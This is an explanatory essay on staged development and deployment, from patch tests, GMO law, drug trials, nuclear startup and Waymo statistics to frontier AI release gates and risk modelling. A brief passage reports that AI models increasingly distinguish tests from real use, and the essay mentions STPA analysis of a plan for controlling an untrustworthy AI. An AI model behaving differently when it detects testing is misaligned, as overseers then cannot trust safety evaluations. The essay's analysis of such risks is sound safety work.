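# Staged development and deployment of powerful technologies: methods, promises and practice in frontier AI

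## What does it mean to develop a powerful technology in stages?

Staged development means bringing a hazardous technology into use in steps, taking each step only if the results of the previous one allow it. For example, hair dye manufacturers advise buyers to test a little dye on a patch of skin, wait about two days, and colour the whole head only if no rash appears. Drug developers and plant breeders do much the same with products that could hurt far more people, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have said they will too.

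The hair dye example illustrates the vocabulary. A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, here an ingredient to which some people are allergic. *Risk* combines the chance that a hazard causes harm with how bad the harm would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines risk in nearly the same way. A strong allergen in a sealed tube is a serious hazard but poses little risk. *Exposure* is how many people or systems a technology can affect at a given stage, and for how long. The patch test limits it to a coin-sized area of one person's skin. A *stage* is a period of development or use with a fixed limit on exposure. A *gate* is the decision point between two stages, where someone compares the evidence with a criterion, such as no rash after two days, and decides whether to proceed, wait or stop.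 *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Someone who passes the patch test still faces some, because a scalp takes more dye than a forearm and an allergy can develop later.

Staging differs from going slowly because it has gates, which are conditions that must be met before the next stage begins. A company that adds users every week regardless of what happens is following a schedule without gates.

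### Collingridge's dilemma

The usual argument for staging starts from a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see the damage but found the car very hard to change.

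A widely used technology is hard to change partly because other technologies depend on it. Changing the car, for example, also means changing the roads, fuel supply and suburbs built around it. There are political obstacles too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, points to the constituencies that form around a technology and want it to continue. Governments face a similar problem with AI, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Rules written too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

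Collingridge thought trying to predict better was futile. He recommended "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where correcting it is inexpensive. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) traces how he applied this idea to nuclear power, high-rise building, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. All of these were hard to correct because they had long lead times, huge units, high capital requirements and specialised infrastructure. He preferred many small units and small steps, and accepted that this meant giving up some economies of scale.

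Staging is one way to follow that advice. It keeps a technology in its early, changeable period for longer, while producing some of the knowledge that would otherwise arrive late. Staging works only if the developer learns something from each stage and can retreat from it.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money and nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of a programme to monitor air pollution, because nobody knew to look for it. The errors may also turn out to be trivial, and when the need is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible path can be just as reasonable. He concludes that predictability is a matter of degree, and that slow, correctable development makes most sense where experience already gives some idea of the danger.

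This weakens Collingridge's general rule more than it weakens the case for staging, which needs only a rough idea of what might go wrong. But staging does need that rough idea. A trial of a hundred cars in 1908 would have revealed bad brakes but not smog.

### A legal version

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), on the release of genetically modified organisms into the environment, states the idea as a "step by step" principle (recital 24). Under it, developers gradually reduce an organism's containment and increase the scale of release, "but only if evaluation of the earlier steps" indicates that the next one is acceptable for human health and the environment.

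Recitals give a law's reasons and are not binding on their own. The articles that follow require the developer to assess the environmental risk before applying, and set separate procedures for field trials and for sale. A national authority must consent to each release, and should do so only once it is satisfied that the release will be safe. A GMO cannot go on the market without satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems it could affect. Once it is on sale, the seller must monitor for delayed or unforeseen effects. The first consent lasts only for a fixed period.

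The lawmakers were this careful because living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, so the effects of a release may be irreversible. The recitals call for ways to retrieve GMOs if a severe risk appears, though it is unclear how to retrieve a plant that has already spread.

Recital 24 treats containment and scale as separate quantities, a distinction that also applies well to AI. A company can give a thousand people a tightly restricted model or give ten people an unrestricted one, and these are different experiments. The directive's approval process applies less well, because it has a public authority decide whether the developer may proceed. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law.

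### The ladder of exposure

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can pass through six steps of development and deployment, each of which generally makes it available to more people and systems, though not every model goes through all six.

| Step | What the model can affect | Can the company go back? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's own computers, unless the model leaks or someone steals it | Yes, by stopping the run or deleting the model |
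| Testing | Evaluators, and any systems the tests connect to | Yes, by ending the tests and retraining |
| Internal deployment | The company's staff, code and research, including its next models | It can switch the model off, but undoing the model's work is harder |
| Limited access | Selected users and the people they serve | Yes, by revoking access |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up | Yes, at a growing cost as customers come to depend on it |
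| Open weights | Anyone who obtains a copy | No |

Even the earliest stage carries risk. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) warned that developing a high-risk system can lead to harm if the system leaks, if someone steals it, or if something goes wrong while the company uses it internally. It therefore suggested that companies consider assessing risks before training as well as before release.

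The steps also overlap. In pre-training, a model spends weeks or months learning from an enormous amount of data. Developers then alternate between further training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so testing is spread over much of development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in its companion report on AI agents, divides the life cycle into three stages (design and development, testing and deployment, operation and monitoring) but cautions that the properties that matter for risk are not confined to single stages. It uses these stages anyway, mainly because existing standards and regulations do.

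Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, and outsiders see little of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will all be deployed internally first. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), this appears to have happened with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a company may also never release a model externally. Switching off an internal model does not undo its earlier actions, which may include rewriting code that other AI systems rely on or launching training runs that shape later models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that no single checkpoint can capture the combined risk. It also finds that legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a system externally, so a problem that starts in testing arises two stages before most of those duties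 apply.

The steps between stages are very uneven in size. In June 2026, OpenAI gave its most powerful model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners approved by the US government, with broad access to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Leading AI systems together already had at least 700 million weekly users by the start of that year. Even if each partner had thousands of people using the model, the next stage could reach thousands of times as many.

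### What a company can take back

Once a model leaves the company, the form of access largely decides whether the company can withdraw it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, drew up a scale from five years of public releases, 2018 to 2022. It has six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, through an interface on the developer's servers
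- cloud-based access, where other people's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API)
- downloadable, where users get the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds
- fully open, where they get the training data and code as well

Solaiman's scale measures how much access outsiders have, so training, testing and internal deployment all count as "fully closed". It makes finer distinctions among more open systems. It also shows that as a system becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study it more easily and less power stays with a few rich companies, but control over misuse weakens.

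A developer can also restrict who can use a model, which Solaiman calls gating. This works fairly well for a hosted model, since the company can monitor how people use it and revoke their access, but it is unreliable for a downloadable model because users can pass the weights on.

Two cases from 2022 show the difference. Meta released a public demo of its language model Galactica and withdrew it within three days, after people pointed to risks such as disinformation. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. The hosted model was a stage, and the company probably meant to have a gate before releasing the weights, but the leak bypassed it.

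A developer cannot fully withdraw a model once its weights are openly released. Bengio and colleagues note that websites can take down their copies, which hinders casual misusers, but determined people can still find or keep one. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot make anyone install a repaired version. The final decision to release the weights therefore has to rest on evidence from earlier stages, when the safeguards were still in place.

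Revoking access is a limited remedy even for a hosted model, because it prevents further use but doesn't recall the text, code or advice that people have already obtained. If someone has already used the model to produce a working cyberattack, shutting the model down can only help prevent later ones.

### Three meanings of "staged release"

Solaiman's scale oddly lists "gradual or staged" as a level of access, though it describes a route through the other levels. She defines it as release over a predetermined period, with time between stages for research and monitoring. This definition leaves open whether bad results would stop the next stage, and that condition is the whole point of recital 24. People also use the term for different practices, and the online essay *Staged release* distinguishes three.

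A developer can limit the hazard by releasing weaker versions first, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. If the developer publishes the weights each time, no release can be undone, and the only decision left at each stage is whether to publish the next version.

A company can also release a model to a few users first, then to progressively larger groups. Bengio and colleagues use "staged" in this sense, and the GPT-5.6 Sol preview fits it. The model keeps all its abilities, but the company limits who can use it. How well this works depends on which users the company chooses and how well it can notice what they do.

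The remaining option is to offer fewer functions first. A company might release a model to many people but leave out fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data), for example, or plugins that connect the model to other software. When the company adds these functions later, it may need to revisit a gate it has already passed. The UK government suggested a new risk assessment when a model gains access to tools, since a model that can act on other systems may be more dangerous than the same model limited to chat.

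A company can combine all three kinds of staging, but it matters which kind the company means, because each leaves something different untested. Testing a weak version cannot show what the strong one will do, a few trusted partners will not behave like the public, and testing a model without tools reveals little about how it will use them.

*Staged release* gives the practice only lukewarm support. It argues that most new models are only slightly better than the last, so there is little change to smooth out, and that a company with excellent testing and monitoring would hardly need to stage at all. It adds that no company seemed to be that good yet, and that staging would matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. That point has since come closer. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a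 model had crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company says it will require stronger safeguards. They released the models with extra safeguards as a precaution.

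## How do engineers assess risk before moving to the next stage?

Before a new stage, engineers in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power look for what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each accident would be, and judge whether they can accept the remaining risk. They have spent decades developing methods for this, so that they do not reach a gate without a usable estimate of the risk. Several AI developers were in that position in 2025, when they said they could not rule out a danger from their models.

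### Finding what could go wrong

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system. An engineer lists each part, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the whole system. In NASA's procedure, the engineer considers the worst potential consequence of each failure, looks for ways to detect or prevent it, and records the residual risk, meaning the problems that nobody could correct.

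Many engineers also score each failure. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center multiplies scores for severity, occurrence (how likely the failure is) and either detection or mitigation to get a "risk priority number". Here is a short FMEA of a bicycle's front brake, with invented scores from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the rider probably won't notice the problem in time.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
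|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable snaps | Front brake stops working | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Dry cable binds | Brake responds late | 6 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| Pads wear down | Bicycle takes longer to stop | 6 | 6 | 2 | 72 |
| Rain wets the pads | Bicycle takes longer to stop | 5 | 8 | 1 | 40 |

Worn pads have the highest priority score. The manufacturer might add a visible wear line to the pads, which would cut the detection score to 1 and the priority score to 36. But a snapped cable is the failure most likely to kill the rider, and it ranks lower only because its rarity offsets its severity when the scores are multiplied. Multiplying the scores is also dubious, since a severity of 6 is not measurably twice as bad as a severity of 3. A sensible engineer deals with the most severe failures whatever their priority scores.

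Engineers still regularly use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and NASA (2024) published a new handbook on a version of it for Goddard's missions. Its main weakness is that the engineer considers one failure at a time. For example, when considering what happens if rain wets the front brake pads on a bike, the engineer might count the rear brake as a backup, even though the rain wets both brakes.

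Chemical engineers often use a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team takes one section of the plant at a time, such as a pipe that carries cooling water, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to the intended flow. For "no flow", the team considers causes such as blocked valves and broken pumps. For "reverse flow", they may notice that chemicals could run back into the water supply. They record the causes and consequences of each deviation, and any existing safeguards. The guide words make the search systematic, but the team still has to know the plant well enough to identify what could go wrong.

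An accident can also happen when every part works as designed. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, and investigators concluded that the lander had probably shut off its engines about 40 metres above the surface. Sensors in the legs registered the jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown. An FMEA could easily miss this because no part failed.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) for such cases. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. For every command, they ask whether an accident could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally,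 they look for possible causes of each dangerous error. For the lander, one such error is giving the "engines off" command too early, which a false signal from the legs could cause. Controllers can be people or organisations as well as software, so analysts can also examine a manager who approves a launch based on out-of-date information.

### Estimating the risk

To build a *fault tree*, engineers start with a possible accident, split it into the events that could cause it, and keep splitting those until they reach failures whose probabilities they can estimate. If either of two rare failures would cause the accident, their probabilities roughly add. If the accident requires both, and the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. An *event tree* works forward from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, through the success or failure of each safeguard to the possible outcomes.

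According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both methods. The nuclear industry took up such estimates after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) became its leading technical guide. NASA took longer, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). An early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from making more, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

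Multiplying failure probabilities can make a system look very safe. Suppose a chemical tank has two automatic shut-off systems, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures have a shared cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a technician who miscalibrates both sensors. Shared causes then disable both systems 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time. Separate failures coincide another 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. The total is 0.00108, or about 1 in 925, which is almost eleven times the result of simply multiplying the two failure rates.

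Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains that it can defeat the purpose of having a backup. Adding a third shut-off system exposed to the same cause would barely help. Three fully independent systems would all fail together 1 time in a million, but the shared cause would disable all three about 1 time in 1,000. The tank's owner would do better to replace one system with a different design that has its own power supply and maintenance crew.

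When engineers lack the data for a fault tree, they often use a *risk matrix*, a grid with frequency categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, fewer than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Cox also argued that these ratings are no basis for dividing a safety budget.

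A matrix can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. For example, a matrix might score frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and call any score below 0.5 "low", with risk defined as frequency times severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 has a risk of 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has a larger risk, 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because both scores are below 0.5. These errors are most likely when severe accidents are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual pattern where people have already worked to prevent severe accidents.

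Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on 12 blood-borne infections in Canada. Their low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix correctly sorted the real infections into low and medium, and it made errors only when they added hypothetical infections to fill gaps in the data. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. That seems fair for sorting a long list of hazards, but a matrix is a poor basis for a gate, where someone has to know how large the risk is.

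### How safe is safe enough?

British law sets an unusually explicit standard, requiring employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, takes its definition from a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and act unless the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Unlike in an ordinary cost-benefit test, a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the example of spending £1 million, which would be obviously disproportionate to spare five workers bruised knees but obviously proportionate to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

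HSE has no formula for cases between those extremes. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, reduced the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The guidance also mentioned a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefits when a risk is close to intolerable. At the value it gave for preventing one death, £1.65 million in 2008, an operator might have to spend about £16 million to prevent one expected death.

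ALARP applies to risks between two limits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Risks above these limits are normally unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. It calls these figures guidelines and says they "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. In British construction, for example, about 1 in 21,000 workers died at work in 1999–2000. HSE is now reviewing its guidance for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

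The chemical tank shows how much a risk estimate can depend on an assumption about shared causes. Suppose the tank needs its shut-off systems once every ten years, and a particular neighbour would die if both failed. If the systems fail independently, the neighbour's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, well inside the limit for the public. Including the shared cause raises the estimate for the same equipment to slightly more than 1 in 10,000, which is over the limit.

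HSE has a further limit for disasters, because the public reacts differently to fifty deaths in one accident than to fifty deaths in separate accidents. It would treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this figure on the risk from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

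### The safety case

Engineers bring the analysis together in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A typical safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into claims about particular hazards, and supports each with reasoning and test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in the UK to 1965, in the nuclear industry.

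The safety case became widely known through the offshore oil industry. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Workers had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing that the valve was missing. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that each operator be required to show the regulator, in a safety case, that its own installation was safe, instead of just following general rules. Regulations in 1992 made this compulsory. The Health and Safety Executive now requires operators of more than 300 offshore installations, along with onshore pipeline networks, to follow the safety cases it has accepted (HSE, 2024).

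Critics worry about confirmation bias when a company has to argue that its own product is safe. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) warned that people with that task tend to look for evidence of safety and overlook the rest. In an earlier example from the British military, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, because the type had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard.

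Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", so that their authors would have to look for dangers. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this. They accept that a badly made safety case is "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They recommend starting the case when design starts and revising it until the system is retired. This would help, but the same company would still be making the argument, so an independent reviewer with the power to reject it matters at least as much.

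### How a nuclear plant passes its gates

New nuclear reactors go through a long series of checks during startup. The International Atomic Energy Agency (2014), in *Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants*, recommends dividing the work into stages with *hold points*, where the operator stops until reviewers have accepted the results so far. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives similar advice in Regulatory Guide 1.68 (2013). Vogtle 3, a reactor in the US state of Georgia, went through these stages between 2021 and 2023.

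| Step | What the operator checks | Vogtle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without fuel | Pumps, valves and pipes at operating heat and pressure | Finished the hot tests in July 2021 |
| Permission to load fuel | Whether the plant meets the criteria in its licence | NRC gave it in August 2022 |
| Fuel loading and further tests | Control rods, coolant flow and instruments | Loading in October 2022 |
| First criticality, when the chain reaction sustains itself | Whether it happens where the physicists predicted | March 2023 |
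| Low-power tests, normally below 5% of full power | Whether the core behaves as calculated | Spring 2023 |
| Rising power, with holds near 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | Output, temperatures, and response to faults and shutdowns | On the grid in April, full power in May 2023 |
| Commercial operation | Whether the plant is ready for routine use | July 2023 |

Engineers found problems during the holds. After fuel loading, tests revealed a vibrating pipe in the cooling system, and the company postponed first criticality to fix it. Workers could still get to the pipe at that stage because fresh fuel is only mildly radioactive. After the reactor reached full power, staff found a degraded seal in the generator, which delayed commercial operation by about a month.

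Engineers can bring a reactor into operation in such small stages because they can control its power closely and have a theory that predicts what each test should show. A mistake at 1% of full power usually does far less harm than the same mistake at 100%. If the chain reaction starts well away from the predicted point, the operators stop and find out why, even though nothing dangerous has happened. Engineers can therefore discover at a gate that they have misunderstood the reactor before the misunderstanding causes an accident.

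### Applying the methods to frontier AI

AI researchers have begun to borrow most of these methods, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" compared with other safety-critical sectors. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published plan for controlling an untrustworthy AI system and found that the method can identify causes of accidents that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius also noted that the frontier companies did not describe any structured method of hazard analysis in detail. STPA suits AI fairly well because analysts can list unsafe commands without knowing how probable they are.

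Companies put more effort into testing what a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three common approaches. Developers may compare a new model with an older one they consider safe. They may test for a "bottleneck", a skill without which an attack would fail. Or they may simulate much of an attack, for example by asking novices to attempt a harmless version with and without the model's help. The bottleneck test uses the same logic as a fault tree. If an attack requires both knowledge and laboratory skill, a model that supplies only the knowledge does not by itself make the attack possible. But the test depends on experts identifying the bottlenecks correctly, and an attacker may find a route that avoids them.

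None of these tests directly measures risk, which also depends on how many people would try an attack, how good the defences are and how much damage would follow. Jackson and colleagues describe how Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to include those factors. Murray's team broke an attack into steps, estimated from past data how often people attempt it and how often each step succeeds, and then asked experts for a range for how much an AI model with given test scores would change each number. They ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges to produce a range for the expected yearly damage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), by Touzet and colleagues, argues for using such estimates for most risks but seeking firm guarantees against events that are unacceptable at any probability.

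Safety cases are also used in AI, but Feakins and colleagues criticize how they are written. Many of them conclude that a model is safe to deploy because its developers tested it and found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft makers show that their engineering decisions made a crash unlikely, as well as that their test planes haven't crashed. An equivalent case for an AI model would cover the choice of training data and methods as well as the final tests.

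ALARP is also hard to apply to a model that might cause human extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a tiny chance of doing so, the severity is in effect infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem, because an owner can stop when the cost of further precautions is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate, so ALARP would require every precaution that helps at all, including not building the model. Someone would have to set a limit on the probability instead. California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a catastrophe partly by more than 50 deaths, almost the same number as in HSE's limit for industrial accidents, but it sets no maximum frequency.

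Even with such a limit, developers could not yet show that they were below it. Nobody has failure rates for frontier AI comparable to those a valve manufacturer can get by testing thousands of valves, and researchers often cannot tell why a model fails. The catastrophes that matter most have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues contrast this lack of data with flood modelling, where forecasters can check their models against flood records. The data may even get worse, because researchers need a record of attacks made without AI for comparison, and they will lose it as attackers come to use AI routinely.

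Shared causes also complicate risk assessment. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, though an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating these connections properly takes a lot of data, since ten uncertain quantities have 45 pairs that might be linked. Safety tests can also share a weakness. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises one test may well recognise the next, so ten reassuring results could provide little more evidence than one.

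Expert judgement fills many of the gaps, but few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons well enough to give useful estimates. Some researchers have asked AI models to play the experts. This is cheaper but somewhat circular, since the systems being assessed would be helping to estimate how dangerous they are.

Jackson and colleagues prefer to build several risk models with different assumptions and see where the results agree. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but both show that one safeguard reduces it more than another. That is enough to decide where to spend money, but to decide whether to move to the next stage, someone has to judge whether the total risk is below a limit. Current risk models cover only some of the ways that AI could cause harm, so their totals are better read as minimums.

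## How much can a small first stage reveal?

When developers cannot calculate a risk in advance, they can expose a few people to the technology and count the harms. If some people are harmed, the count gives a rough estimate of the rate. Everyone hopes for a count of zero at a gate, but that result is harder to interpret.

### The rule of three

Suppose 300 people take a new drug and none of them has a serious reaction. Call the true chance of a reaction *p*. Each person has a 1 − *p* chance of being fine, so if the reactions are independent, the chance that all *n* people are fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, find the value at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

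(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 people, the bound is 1 in 100. If the drug harmed 1 person in 100, about one in twenty trials of this size would still show no harm. A single serious reaction among the 300 would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 63.

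Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* During the boom in keyhole surgery, some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications, so Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They recommend the formula for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 5%, but that limit offers little reassurance about a complication as serious as a severed bile duct.

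The rule gives an upper limit, which people sometimes misuse as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use everything they know and be "candid" rather than "conservative". If a closely related drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 5,000, a trial of 300 patients with no cases is no reason to raise the estimate to 1 in 100. It also gives little reason to lower the estimate, because a trial of that size would miss a 1-in-5,000 reaction 94% of the time.

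Adding up several of these limits also exaggerates the risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If none of 300 patients has any of ten side effects, the limit for each is 1%, and the ten limits sum to 10%. But the limit for having at least one of the ten is also 1%, because none of the 300 patients had any.

### Drug trials

Drug developers test a new medicine in three phases before approval and monitor it afterwards in a fourth. The trial sizes below are typical, though they vary a lot between diseases.

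| Phase | People | Main purpose | Highest harm rate consistent with a clean result (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20–100 | Find a tolerable dose | 3–14% |
| II | 100–300 | See whether the drug seems to work, and look for common side effects | 1–3% |
| III | 300–3,000 | Compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment | 0.1–1% |
| IV | Thousands to millions, after approval | Find rare and delayed harms | 3 in a million for a million users, if doctors report every case |

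The phase III figures slightly overstate what the trials can detect, because often only half the participants take the new drug. Aronson concludes in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* that a reaction nobody saw in 1,000 people may still affect up to 0.3% of those who take the drug later.

Phase IV exists because a dangerous drug can easily pass the first three phases. Suppose a drug kills 1 in 10,000 of the people who take it. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is a 74% chance that none of them will die from it. If five million people then take it, about 500 will die from it. The developer would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one death, and might attribute a single death to chance.

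Something similar happened with RotaShield, a vaccine for infants that US regulators approved in 1998. In its trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with 1 of about 4,600 infants given a placebo. Chance could easily explain that difference. Within a year of approval, doctors' reports to a national surveillance system had exposed the problem, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. The extra risk was roughly 1 in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants.

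### Driverless cars

Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that the same arithmetic becomes forbidding. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. (The rate has barely changed since. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced in April 2026 that it was 1.10 in 2025.)

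That figure assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to measure a fleet's death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, they would need about 11 billion miles if it is 20% safer and 215 billion if it is only 5% safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

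Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since run what amounts to a very large pilot. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. But the record includes at least one death. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the path of another car and died. This death counts in the comparison even if the Waymo was not at fault, because the human death rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. Even if it was the only one, the upper bound is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate, though the comparison is rough because Waymo's cars drive mostly in cities. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because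 it has not yet driven enough miles to make one.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

In three cities Waymo had no serious-injury crashes at all. Its website gives each of them a 100% reduction, but they are not equally good evidence:

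| City | Miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of seeing none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

An average group of human drivers would have about a 15% chance of matching Waymo's perfect record in Atlanta, but luck is not a plausible explanation for Waymo's record in Los Angeles.

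These are the company's own comparisons, though it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

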